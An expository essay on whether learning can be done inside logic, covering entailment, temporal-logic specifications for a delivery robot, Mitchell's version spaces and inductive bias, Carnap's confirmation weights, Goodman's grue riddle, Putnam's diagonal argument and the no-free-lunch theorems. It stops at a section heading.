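# Logic and machine learning: can learning be done inside logic, and can what is learned be described in it?

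## What is being asked when logic is set against learning?

Logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. In machine learning, a branch of computer science, programs derive rules from examples, so people don't have to write the rules by hand. *Symbolic Logic meets Machine Learning* (Belle, 2020) describes the two as camps that have loosely divided artificial intelligence.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed to write down in a formal language what a system needs to know, and to let a general-purpose algorithm derive from it what the system should do. Belle's survey *On the relevance of logic for AI* contrasts this programme with the view of Bengio and colleagues that "machine learning is the only viable approach" to AI that can operate in complicated real-world environments.

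Logic alone seems unable to learn, because deduction only draws out what its premises already contain, while learning reaches conclusions that go beyond the data. But a system that has learned something still behaves in a definite way, and perhaps we can state that behaviour as logical properties and prove that the system has them.

Engineers have doubted the last step. Ken Frith, writing to a mailing list on safety-critical systems, asked how anyone could give satisfactory assurance for a system that changes itself as it keeps learning. When MIRI, a research institute concerned with the safety of advanced AI, put his question to the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, she said that verifying such systems was difficult and a subject of active research. Singh and Chawla (2025) are more confident. In *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, they list proofs that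 a trained model satisfies safety properties among the things formal methods can supply.

### Entailment, and what it leaves out

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. Deduction is inference that draws only entailed conclusions. For example, the premises "if it rains, the road is wet" and "it is raining" entail that the road is wet, because the road is wet in every situation where both premises are true.

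Entailment is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Logicians write $\Gamma \models \varphi$ for "the premises $\Gamma$ entail $\varphi$", so monotonicity is the rule that if $\Gamma \models \varphi$, then $\Gamma \cup \Delta \models \varphi$ for any further premises $\Delta$. The rule holds because a new premise can only rule situations out, and whatever holds in all of the old situations holds in all of those that remain. The wet road still follows if we add the premise that it is Tuesday, or even that the council has built a roof over the road. The roof is a reason to give up the rule about rain, but the conclusion still follows as long as that rule is among the premises.

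Now take away the rule and keep only a record: on thirty rainy mornings, the road was wet. A neighbour concludes that rain always wets this road. The record does not entail that, because there is a situation in which every line of it is true and the thirty-first rainy morning finds the road dry under its new roof. The neighbour has made an inductive step, a move from observed cases to a claim about unobserved ones that the observations do not entail. Monotonicity fails here as well, since one more line in the record can be enough to make a sensible neighbour take the conclusion back. (Logicians have built non-monotonic logics, in which new premises can cancel old conclusions. The word "logic" on its own usually means the classical, monotonic kind.)

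### Learners and agents

A learner is a procedure that takes data and returns a hypothesis, a candidate rule or function that explains the data. The hypothesis may be a sentence, like the neighbour's rule about rain, or the millions of numerical weights in a neural network. Course notes from Virginia Tech define learning as creating or updating a knowledge base from examples. They add that most machine learning courses never consider hypotheses in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists".

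When the hypothesis is a sentence, the role of entailment can be stated exactly. In Belle's formulation, the learner has background knowledge $B$ and examples $D$, and looks for a hypothesis $H$ such that $B \cup H \models D$. In the road example, $B$ is the list of mornings on which it rained, $D$ is the list of mornings on which the road was wet, and $H$ is the rule that rain always wets the road. Here the hypothesis and background entail the data, whereas a purely deductive learner would need the background and data to entail the hypothesis. Belle points out that $H = D$ meets the condition trivially, but then the learner only repeats the record and predicts nothing. Belle excludes that answer by restricting the form of $H$, and the data do not entail this restriction. A learner with no such preference among hypotheses provably cannot generalize beyond its data.

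Unlike a bare learner, an agent acts over time. In the standard formal picture, which the University of Bucharest teaches in its logic course, the environment is always in one of a finite set of states, and the agent has a set of actions, each of which changes the state. A run is an alternating sequence of states and actions. The agent's policy is the function that chooses its next action from what it has observed so far. Some agents get their policy from a learner before they start work and keep it fixed. Others, the kind that worried Frith, keep revising it as they work.

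### Two properties of a delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building. Its owners want it never to enter the stairwell, where it would fall, and they want it to deliver every parcel that it picks up. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states, has operators for requirements of this sort. $\mathbf{G}\,p$ ("always $p$") is true at a moment if $p$ is true then and at every later moment. $\mathbf{F}\,p$ ("eventually $p$") is true if $p$ is true then or at some later moment. $\mathbf{X}\,p$ ("next $p$") is true if $p$ is true one step on. The two requirements become:

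- $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{stairwell}$: at every moment, the robot is not in the stairwell.
- $\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{pickup} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{delivered})$: at every moment, if the robot picks up a parcel, then at that moment or a later one it delivers it.

The stairwell formula is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A finite run is enough to show a violation, because once the robot is in the stairwell, nothing it does later can make the formula true. The delivery formula is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens, and no finite run can show a violation of it. A robot that has carried a parcel for six hours may still deliver it in the seventh. Adding a deadline, as in "Deliver within a hundred steps", makes the formula a safety property, because a hundred steps without a delivery are enough to show a violation.

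Requirements on real robots soon exceed what plain LTL can express. Michael Fisher, who works on verifying agents with a small logical decision-maker at the top level, gave an example in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (Muehlhauser 2014): when someone asks the robot something, the probability that it replies within 30 seconds is at least 80%. Stating this requires a logic with both clock time and probability. Fisher would also like to verify what the robot believes and intends, but he warned that researchers had not yet studied such combinations of logics in much detail.

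A policy satisfies a formula when every run it can produce in a given model of the environment makes the formula true. Verifying the policy means proving that it satisfies the formula. Neither formula depends on where the policy came from, whether an engineer wrote it line by line or a learner produced it from a million simulated deliveries.

The robot does not need to know any logic for this either. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed AI), distinguish two easily confused uses of logic. A logic can be an internal language, in which the agent reasons, or an external one, in which a designer specifies and verifies what the agent does. They would like one language to serve both purposes but think this is mostly infeasible. An agent acting in real time needs a language that takes little computation, while its designer needs one expressive enough to cover everything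 the agent might do.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

"Logic can learn" and "logic cannot learn" are both ambiguous. Someone who says either may have in mind any of these claims:

1. Learning is deduction.
2. One can write a learning program in a logical language.
3. A logic can describe the change that learning makes.
4. A logic can describe the result of learning.

The boldest of these claims is that learning is deduction, and the example of the wet road counts against it. Part of its appeal comes from the word "learning", which has many meanings, as Josef Urban remarked to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning*. His example was clause learning in SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause that helps it avoid the same dead end later. For instance,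 from "if it rains, the road is wet" and "if the road is wet, it is slippery", one can derive "if it rains, the road is slippery". The solver gets faster, but the new clause was already a consequence of the old ones, and Urban called the element of generalisation quite limited. A more serious defence of the claim moves the inductive step into extra premises. Dietterich's *Learning at the Knowledge Level* provides tools for judging that move by describing a program through the knowledge and goals one can ascribe to it.

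One can trivially write a learning program in a logical language. In Prolog, for example, a program is a set of logical rules, and running it means searching for a proof. Temple University's course *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* includes a Prolog version of candidate elimination, an algorithm that learns a concept (say, "red things") from objects described by size, colour and shape. The algorithm starts with every hypothesis its language can express and removes those that the classified examples contradict, and each removal is a deduction. But if the only example so far is a large red circle that belongs to the concept, "red things" and "circles" both remain. These hypotheses classify a red square differently, and deduction alone cannot determine which is right.

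The point holds for every computable learner, neural networks included. Prolog can express any computable function. So for any learner that runs on a computer there is a set of logical sentences $P$ describing it, such that

$$P \models \mathit{output}(d, h)$$

whenever the learner, given the data $d$, returns the hypothesis $h$. (If the learner uses random numbers, count them as part of $d$.) Every run of every learner is in this sense a deduction. What the deduction establishes, however, is that the program returns $h$. It does not establish that $h$ is true. From the neighbour's record and a description of the neighbour's method, it follows that the method yields "rain always wets this road". It does not follow that the road will be wet tomorrow. One could just as well write a perverse learner in Prolog, which reads the same thirty lines and returns "the next rainy morning will be dry",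 and its run would be an equally good proof.

Monotonicity is not an obstacle either. A learner may return $h$ on thirty mornings' data and replace it with $h'$ after the thirty-first, but $\mathit{output}(d, h)$ and $\mathit{output}(d', h')$ are statements about two different sets of data, and $P$ entails both. So being able to write learners in Prolog refutes only the crudest form of "logic cannot learn", the claim that no program made of logical rules could ever learn anything. The step from data to hypothesis is still inductive.

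The claim that a logic can describe the change that learning makes concerns a different object, the passage from one state of knowledge to the next. Thomas Bolander told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, that he had turned to dynamic epistemic logic because he wanted to model how an agent's knowledge changes when someone acts or an event occurs. *Formal Methods in DAI* has a related notation in which $[a]p$ means that $p$ holds after every way of carrying out the action $a$. If $a$ is "read the thirty-first line of the record", the formula can state what the agent believes afterwards, but someone still has to supply the rule by which the agent arrives at that belief. *Logic and Learning*, a University of Pennsylvania report, applies logic from further outside the learning process. It argues for using model theory, the mathematical study of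 formulas and the structures that make them true, to analyse and design systems for automated scientific discovery.

The robot example relies on the claim that a logic can describe the result of learning, and Singh and Chawla need the same claim. It is independent of the claim that learning is deduction. Even if a learner reaches its policy by a process that no one would call reasoning, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{stairwell}$ is still either true or false of that policy. It is harder to say whether anyone can find out which, and whether the formula captures what the owners meant.

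### Vassev on specification, Belle on cooperation

Emil Vassev worked on self-adaptive systems at the Irish software research centre Lero and on projects with NASA and the European Space Agency. In a 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser, *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, he said that AI needs knowledge representation, which one can regard as a formal specification of the system's "brain", and that this specification has to be an open-world model to allow for learning. He did not define "open-world", but in knowledge representation it usually means that whatever the model leaves unstated counts as unknown, whereas a closed-world model counts it as false. A system that takes every unstated fact to be false has nothing left to find out. An open-world model therefore allows for learning inside a logical description, but it does not explain how the system learns.

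Vassev was more detailed about the behaviour of the finished system. He thought that engineers can formalise basically any property that they can measure, quantify or express as a function. For a safety property, they formalise the undesirable states together with behaviour that never leads to them. His example for a self-driving car was a rule that slows it to 20 mph near children or a school. He thought liveness was harder, and mentioned it together with uncertainty and partial satisfaction. The LTL formula for the delivery robot is hardly longer than the one for the stairwell, so the difficulty can't be in writing "eventually"; it more plausibly arises where success comes in degrees. He thought ethics, feelings and cultural differences were beyond the formal methods of the day. He held that 100% safety is impossible and that formal methods complement testing without replacing it. He guessed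 that combining the two might give "up to 99%", but said this was intuition. Vassev (2016) returned to the subject in *Safe artificial intelligence and formal methods (position paper)*, where learning was part of his concern. He wrote that search engines constantly learn to respond better, and that AI of this kind may in future go beyond what its makers intended.

Belle's 2020 survey argues most directly against opposing logic to learning, calling the dichotomy "not very constructive, and perhaps even ill-formed". It groups the evidence into three strands: problems that either logical or learning methods can solve, learning whose output is logical formulas, and the use of logic to support machine learning. The third strand includes checking a trained system against a specification, for instance that it never labels an object both a cat and a dog, or that its outcomes show no gender bias.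 Belle also argues that logic can deal with continuous quantities, which are commonly thought to belong to probability and learning. Formulas are discrete objects, but a formula such as $x > 5$ covers uncountably many numbers.

Weighted model counting is an example of how close the cooperation can be. It turns a question about probability into a question about which situations satisfy a formula. Suppose the rule is "if it rains, the road is wet", and "it rains" has weight 3 and "the road is wet" has weight 2. A situation's weight is the product of the weights of the statements that are true in it, or 1 if neither is true. The rule permits three situations: dry weather and a dry road (weight 1), dry weather and a wet road (2), and rain and a wet road (6). These weights total 9, so the probability of rain is 6/9, or two thirds. The situations with a wet road total 8, so the probability of rain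 given a wet road is 6/8, or three quarters. Programs that do this on a large scale reuse techniques from SAT solvers, including clause learning.

The logic here does the inference, however, and the weights are learned from data. Belle describes a program that learns the structure of a probabilistic model by scoring each candidate on how probable it makes the data, then subtracting a penalty for size. That penalty is a preference for simple hypotheses, and the data do not entail it any more than they entail the restriction on $H$.

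Urban's own field, automated theorem proving, divides the work in a similar way. A learner guesses which of the thousands of theorems in a library will help to prove a new one, and a prover then looks for the proof. A bad guess wastes time but cannot make the prover accept a false theorem. Urban reported in 2013 that large-library methods could automatically prove about 47% of the 14,000 small lemmas in Flyspeck, a project to verify a proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. He thought the strongest systems were those that alternate between proving and learning from the proofs. Research on such combinations continues, now often called neurosymbolic AI. *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (Demers, 2025) profiles a researcher who has spent much of his career combining logic, probability and machine learning.

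So the two camps can work together, as Belle argues persuasively. The gap between data and hypothesis is a separate issue, which Belle acknowledges when discussing rule learning. A program given a finite list of families may propose that any parent of a parent is a grandparent. Standard methods can ensure that the rule is consistent with the listed families, but Belle finds this "somewhat unsatisfactory" because the rule also covers infinitely many unlisted families.

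## Can a machine learn by deduction alone?

Forty years before Belle voiced unease about the grandparent rule, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell turned the same worry into a short proof. His earlier paper *Version Spaces* (Mitchell 1977) introduced candidate elimination, the method behind Temple University's Prolog program, and discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The hypotheses that candidate elimination has not yet ruled out form the version space. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell 1980), he considered what happens when the version space starts with every possible hypothesis in it.

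### Sixteen hypotheses and no prediction

Suppose the delivery robot has to learn which parcels the post room accepts. It can detect whether a parcel is sealed, whether it is addressed and whether it is insured. The code 110 stands for a parcel that is sealed and addressed but not insured. There are $2^3 = 8$ kinds of parcel. A concept is any set of kinds, so there are $2^8 = 256$ concepts, any of which might be the post room's rule. The robot's hypothesis language is unbiased, meaning it can express all 256, including odd ones such as "accept only 010 and 101".

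The post room accepts a 111 and a 110, and refuses a 011 and a 101. Each answer halves the version space, from 256 to 128, 64, 32 and 16. Each halving is a deduction, as long as the answers are correct and the post room decides by these three features alone. The 16 remaining rules all give the same answers for the four kinds of parcel the robot has tried. For the other four (000, 001, 010 and 100), each possible combination of answers belongs to exactly one rule.

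Mitchell's learner labels a new object only when all the surviving hypotheses give it the same label. A purely deductive learner has to work like this, because the data entail a label only if it is correct under every hypothesis they leave open. But a 100 is accepted under eight of the sixteen surviving hypotheses and refused under the other eight. The same holds for 000, 001 and 010, so the robot can't label any of the four.

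More examples don't help the learner classify objects it hasn't seen. Let $x$ be any such object and $h$ any surviving hypothesis, and let $h'$ be the hypothesis that agrees with $h$ everywhere except on $x$. The language can express $h'$ because it can express every set. No example concerns $x$, so $h'$ survives too. The survivors therefore come in pairs that disagree about $x$, and exactly half of them accept it. Even after the robot has tried seven of the eight kinds, two hypotheses remain, and they disagree about the eighth, so the robot still can't label it. Mitchell concluded that an unbiased learner does no better than a program that stores its examples and looks them up.

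A deductive system can still take in new facts. If the robot adds "the post room accepts 010" to its record, it can answer a question that it couldn't answer before. If someone gives it the rule that the post room refuses all unsealed parcels, it can draw a new conclusion about each unsealed parcel it meets. Databases and theorem provers do this routinely. But the robot can't deduce the rule from its record.

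### Restricting the language

Now suppose the robot considers only conjunctions, such as "sealed and not insured". A conjunction can require a feature, forbid it or ignore it, so there are $3^3 = 27$ of them, or 28 if we include the concept that accepts nothing. The post room accepted both 111 and 110, so the conjunction must ignore insurance and can't forbid a seal or an address. That leaves "accept everything", "sealed", "addressed", and "sealed and addressed". The refusal of 011 rules out "accept everything" and "addressed", and the refusal of 101 rules out "sealed". Only "sealed and addressed" remains, and it implies that the post room will refuse all four unseen kinds.

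The robot now makes four predictions from the same data that gave it none before, because someone excluded most of the hypotheses before the first parcel arrived. The share excluded grows very quickly with the number of features. With five yes/no features, there are $3^5 = 243$ conjunctions and $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) subsets, so the language can express only about one subset in 18 million.

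A different restriction gives different predictions. Suppose the robot considers only hypotheses that accept a parcel when two particular features match, meaning that the parcel has both or neither. There are three such hypotheses, and only "the seal and the address match" fits all four examples. It accepts 000 and 001, which the conjunction rejects. Most people would choose the conjunction because they know that post rooms don't usually take parcels with neither a seal nor an address, but the four examples don't contain that information.

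Data can still count against a restriction. If the post room accepts a 000, no conjunction fits the record, so the version space is empty. The robot can then deduce that either an answer was wrong or the post room isn't following a conjunction, but not which language to try next.

Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on concept learning, attributes the success of candidate elimination to this implicit assumption that the target is a conjunction. But an inductive bias needn't exclude any concepts. The online textbook artint.info contrasts the language bias of candidate elimination with the preference bias of decision-tree learning. A decision tree classifies an object through a series of questions about it. Trees can represent all 256 concepts, but the learner prefers small trees. For our parcels, "sealed and addressed" needs a tree with two questions, and "the seal and the address match" needs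 three. No other concept that fits the data has a tree as small as the conjunction's, so a learner that finds the smallest tree will choose the conjunction, even though fifteen other hypotheses are still consistent with the record and nothing in the record favours small trees.

### Carnap's weights

One could object that requiring unanimity is too strict. A sensible learner relies on probabilities, and perhaps logic can provide them even when it can't provide certainty.

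David Hume's argument about induction gives a reason to doubt that it can. Hume argued that deduction can't show that induction will succeed, because there is no contradiction in supposing that it fails. Nor can we appeal to its past successes, because inferring future success from past success is itself an induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, extend the first part of this argument to probability. There is also no contradiction in supposing that induction is unlikely to succeed, so deduction alone can't establish the odds that it will.

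In the parcel example, the obvious way to get probabilities is to give the sixteen survivors equal weight. Eight accept a 100 and eight refuse it, so the probability that a 100 is accepted is one half, as it is for each of the other three unseen kinds. The robot still has no reason to expect one answer more than the other.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same problem when he tried to build a logic of induction on top of deductive logic. Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), starts from state-descriptions. A state-description is a complete description of a possible world, listing for every individual which properties it has. Evidence $e$ entails a hypothesis $h$ if $h$ holds in every state-description in which $e$ holds. Carnap wanted to say in addition that $e$ supports $h$ to degree 3/4 if $h$ holds in three quarters of them. To make "three quarters" meaningful he assigned each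 state-description a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. If $m$ is the total weight of the state-descriptions in which a sentence holds, the degree of confirmation is

$$c(h, e) = \frac{m(e \wedge h)}{m(e)}.$$

Carnap showed that giving all state-descriptions the same weight makes learning impossible, though it looks neutral. Suppose there are 101 individuals and one property, and we have examined 100 of the individuals. Only two state-descriptions fit our record, and they differ only on the last individual, like the pairs in Mitchell's proof. They have equal weight, so the probability that the last individual has the property is 1/2, whether 100 of the others had it, or 50, or none.

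So Carnap chose other weights. He grouped the state-descriptions in which the same number of individuals have the property, regardless of which ones. He called each group a structure-description, gave all the groups equal weight, and divided each group's weight equally among its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, lists the groups for four individuals. If the individuals are four rainy mornings and the property is that the road is wet, the weights are as follows.

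| Wet mornings out of four | State-descriptions in the group | Weight of the group | Weight of each state-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/5 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Suppose the road was wet on the first three mornings. Two state-descriptions remain: "wet on all four", with weight 1/5, and "wet on the first three and dry on the fourth", with weight 1/20. The probability of a wet fourth morning is $\frac{1/5}{1/5 + 1/20} = 4/5$. In general, with one property, if $s$ of $n$ observed individuals had it, the probability that the next one has it is

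$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The neighbour with thirty wet mornings gets 31/32. This rule does learn from experience, and it needs only a definition of the weights and some arithmetic.

But the learning comes from the weights. A world in which all four mornings are wet weighs six times as much as any particular world with two wet mornings and two dry ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an inductive bias towards the "uniformity of the world". Carnap acknowledged that the weights were a choice. He thought there were compelling reasons to treat all individuals alike, but he wrote that equal weights for the groups could be justified only by the consequences of the definition, not by any immediately recognizable feature of it. Treating individuals alike isn't enough for learning. Given Carnap's other basic axioms, it guarantees only that seeing a wet morning never lowers the probability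 that the next one is wet.

The result also depends on the language. Carnap's general formula for a language with several properties is $(s+w)/(n+k)$, where $k$ is the number of complete combinations of properties an individual can have, and $w$ is the number of those combinations that include the property in question. Adding the word "windy" to the neighbour's language, with no new observations and no record of wind, gives four combinations, two of which include "wet". The probability of a wet road on the next rainy morning then drops from 31/32 (about 0.97) to 32/34 (about 0.94).

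General laws get lower probabilities. If a world has a million rainy mornings and the road was wet on all thirty observed so far, the law "rain always wets this road" has a probability of only about 31 in a million, which falls to zero as the total number of mornings grows without limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap responded by measuring support for a law by the probability that its next instance holds, which is still 31/32. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to wear boots tomorrow, but less helpful to someone who wants to assert the law itself.

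Carnap later widened his system to a continuum of methods, with a parameter $\lambda$ that sets how quickly predictions shift from the initial weights to the observed frequency. For a time he compared choosing a method to choosing a saw or a car, which people replace when it stops working well, but he came to prefer a more principled choice. He had already remarked in 1950 that, for any two inductive methods, the first does better than the second in some possible worlds. So probability lets a logical system predict, but only after someone has chosen the weights.

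### Grue emeralds

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is about the vocabulary a learner uses to describe its data. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of University of Notre Dame course notes, starts with a thousand green emeralds. They clearly seem to support "all emeralds are green". Now call an object grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. All thousand emeralds are also grue, but if all emeralds are grue, the next one we dig up will be blue.

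Carnap's formula does not avoid this problem. If the language has the word "green", the formula gives a probability of 1001/1002 that the next emerald is green. If the language has "grue" instead, the formula gives the same probability that the next emerald is grue, and therefore blue.

*Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (Broadview Press, 2011) gives the standard reply to the natural objection that "grue" is a cheat because its definition mentions a time and that of "green" doesn't. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before now and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time, because a green object is one that is grue and observed before now, or bleen and not observed before now.

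The parcels show that this matters for learning programs too. Suppose the robot has a sensor for "matched" (seal and address both present or both absent) instead of its sensor for "addressed". It loses no information, because it can still work out whether a parcel is addressed from "sealed" and "matched". If it again considers only conjunctions, two hypotheses now fit the same four examples, "matched" and "sealed and matched". They give different labels to 000 and 001, so the robot can no longer label those parcels. "Consider only conjunctions" is therefore not a definite bias until someone has chosen the features.

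Goodman's own solution was that we should project "green" rather than "grue" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in successful predictions far more often. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this solution is inadequate. Even if it works, it relies on how people have used words, which is not a matter of logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that the riddle concerns which language to adopt before inductive reasoning starts, and that degrees of confirmation are always relative to a language. This position is consistent, but it puts part of the inductive bias into the choice of vocabulary, where we can't examine it using the logic.

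### Putnam's sequence

Hilary Putnam's objection of 1963 was more ambitious. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018) that Putnam took Carnap to be seeking a universal learning machine and set out to prove that there can't be one. Such a machine would have to be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. It would also have to learn every computable pattern eventually, meaning that whenever a program generates the data, the machine should from some point on give the correct next item a probability above one half.

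No machine can do both. Given any computable machine, we can build a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we calculate the probability the machine gives to "wet". If it is above one half, we make the next morning dry, and otherwise we make it wet. The machine therefore never gives the item that comes next a probability above one half. The sequence is computable because the machine is, and the short program that generates the sequence predicts every item correctly.

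Carnap's rule gives the next morning a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ of being wet, where $s$ is the number of wet mornings among the $n$ observed so far. We can defeat the rule by making each morning dry if this probability is above 1/2 and wet otherwise. The probability starts at 1/2, so the first morning is wet. It then rises to 2/3, so the second is dry. It falls back to 2/4, so the third is wet, and rises to 3/5, so the fourth is dry. The mornings alternate in this way for ever. The pattern is easy to spot, but the rule misses it because it only counts wet mornings and ignores their order.

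Carnap replied that the objection didn't apply to his published methods, because they didn't assume any order among individuals. For an ordered sequence he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. Strict alternation is such a law, so a method built this way could learn it. Putnam's own example, that the prime-numbered positions are red, is not a law of finite span. Putnam had claimed that existing scientific methods could establish a law like this, so an adequate inductive logic should be able to as well. Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider it. He may well be right about physicists, but he has then decided in advance which patterns are worth looking for, and the diagonal construction will still produce a computable sequence that defeats the improved method.

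Putnam thought scientists did better. They propose hypotheses over time and use the earliest one that the data haven't contradicted. If someone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it for good, which theorists call learning in the limit. The method uses deduction to eliminate hypotheses but not to propose them. Sterkenburg argues that Putnam's method has the same weakness as Carnap's, because once a program fixes which hypotheses come up and in what order, the whole procedure is computable, and one can build a sequence that defeats it.

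Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of complexity, tried in 1964 to design a predictor that would do as well as any other. One version takes a weighted average of the predictions of all computable probability models, giving each some positive weight. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that it converges to the right probabilities whatever computable process generates the data. It can do this only because it isn't computable itself. Leonid Levin later made a related version rigorous. It uses a wider class of models, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and the average of all the models belongs to the class. But the predictions calculated from that average still aren't computable. A program can approximate them but can't determine how close the approximation is. Getting an actual forecast requires stopping the approximation at some point,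 and if a program determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and no longer universal.

### No free lunch for neural networks either

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved general results about learning algorithms, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. In the parcel example, any learner that guesses a label for each of the four unseen kinds gets two of them wrong on average across the sixteen concepts that are still possible. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

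That conclusion depends on averaging over all possible situations with equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming a world in which nothing can be learned, which they see no reason to accept. They note that it corresponds to the equal weighting of state-descriptions that Carnap rejected. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) goes further and argues that the theorems contradict our experience because they ignore the structure of the world. If one assumes a general bias towards structured environments and prefers the simplest theory that fits, one can prove that inductive learning works. That may well be a good assumption about our world, but the proof depends on it.

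Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that doesn't need the average. Any algorithm that takes only data as input will do badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. They don't infer that all learning is unjustified, because many standard algorithms also take as input a model that states what the user assumes about the problem, and one can prove that these algorithms do well relative to that model. These assumptions don't all have to rest on one principle such as the uniformity of nature. The robot, for example, needs to know something about post rooms but doesn't need a theory of the universe. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, they point out that every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inductions need the same one.

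Neural networks have this problem too, even though nobody writes down a hypothesis language for them. A large enough network can represent all 256 parcel concepts, and sixteen of them fit the four examples perfectly. If the trained network refuses a 000, the examples didn't entail that refusal. It came from the network's architecture, initial weights and training procedure, and a different choice of these might have produced a network that accepts a 000.

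Sterkenburg says that every computable learner, including a deep network, has a restrictive bias. He discusses a 2025 experiment in which Mingard and colleagues set the weights of a simple kind of network at random and looked at what it computed. The networks were learning Boolean functions, which map yes/no inputs to a yes/no output, as the parcel concepts do. Functions with short descriptions turned up far more often than complicated ones, and this held for each of the several ways the researchers drew the weights. Mingard and colleagues suggest that this preference for simplicity helps explain why networks generalize well to real data. They also see a resemblance to Solomonoff's predictor, but Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison explains much. "Simple" here means simple according to one family of compression algorithms, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data that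 preference suits.

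## Does learning become deduction once its assumptions are written down?

The parcel robot could not predict anything until someone restricted it to conjunctions. If we give it that restriction as a premise, "the post room's rule is a conjunction", along with the four answers in its record, its predictions follow by ordinary deduction.

Mitchell turned this into a general definition in a later textbook, and the lecture notes *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* set it out. Take a learner $L$, a set of examples $D$ and a new case $x$, and write $L(x, D)$ for the label the learner gives to $x$. The inductive bias of $L$ is any minimal set of assertions $B$ such that

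$$B \wedge D \wedge x \vdash L(x, D)$$

for every new case, whatever the target concept and whichever examples of it the learner has seen. The symbol $\vdash$ means that one can derive what stands on its right from what stands on its left.

For the conjunctive learner, $B$ is the assertion that the target is a conjunction. Let $x$ be 100, a parcel with a seal but no address or insurance. $B$ and the four answers in $D$ leave "sealed and addressed" as the only possible target, so the post room will refuse $x$. A program that only looks up stored examples needs no $B$, because its answers are already in $D$.

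The derivation is valid whether or not $B$ is true. If the post room accepts parcels whose seal and address match, the robot still derives that the post room will refuse a 000, and the robot is wrong. So even with the assumption written down, learning still needs an inductive step, which is now to adopt $B$. But $B$ is a sentence, so people can look for evidence for or against it.

### LEX, MRS and AQ11

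Thomas Dietterich doubted that every learner has a $B$ of this kind. His *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (1986) builds on Allen Newell's proposal that we can describe a computer system without mentioning its program, by ascribing goals and knowledge to it and predicting that it will do whatever it knows will achieve its goals. We make the same kind of prediction when we expect a colleague who knows it is raining and wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. Descriptions at this knowledge level ignore how long reasoning takes, so a system counts as knowing everything its knowledge entails.

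Dietterich examined learning programs at the knowledge level. LEX, a program that Mitchell and others built, learned to solve integrals. It started with the legal steps of integration and found out through practice which steps were worth trying. It became faster, but it learned nothing at the knowledge level because the legal steps already entailed every solution it would ever find. The same is true of a SAT solver that derives new clauses. Dietterich called this kind of improvement symbol-level learning.

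MRS, a logical reasoning system, gains knowledge when a user tells it a new fact, and can then answer questions that it couldn't answer before. Everything it knows afterwards follows from its earlier knowledge together with the new fact, so Dietterich called this deductive knowledge-level learning.

In Dietterich's illustration, AQ11, a rule learner by Ryszard Michalski and colleagues, learns what makes an object "pretty" from three objects. Suppose that a large red circle and a small red square are pretty and a large blue circle isn't. The rules "red things are pretty", "things that are red or small are pretty" and "things that are red or square are pretty" all fit these examples. The first implies that a small blue square isn't pretty, while the other two imply that it is. AQ11 selects the rule with the fewest disjuncts (alternatives joined by "or"), so it selects the first and concludes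 that the small blue square isn't pretty. This conclusion is new to the system, and the examples don't entail it. Dietterich called this nondeductive knowledge-level learning, and it is the only one of his three classes that contains an inductive step.

AQ11 would belong to the same class as MRS if we assumed it had known all along that prettiness depends on a single conjunction of features, because its conclusion would then be a deduction. Dietterich objects that we would have to ascribe new knowledge to AQ11 for every further domain, although nobody has changed the program. In its best-known application, the diagnosis of soybean diseases, we would have to say it knew, for instance, that each disease has a short description in terms of leaves, stems and weather. We would be inferring this knowledge from what the system did, whereas Newell's method was meant to predict what a system will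 do from what it knows.

This objection is strong against calling AQ11 knowledgeable, but weaker against Mitchell's definition, which doesn't require the learner to know $B$. Mitchell uses $B$ for what someone who relies on the learner has to assume. A farmer who follows AQ11's rules assumes that soybean diseases have short descriptions, whether or not we call the program knowledgeable.

### Preferences are harder to state than restrictions

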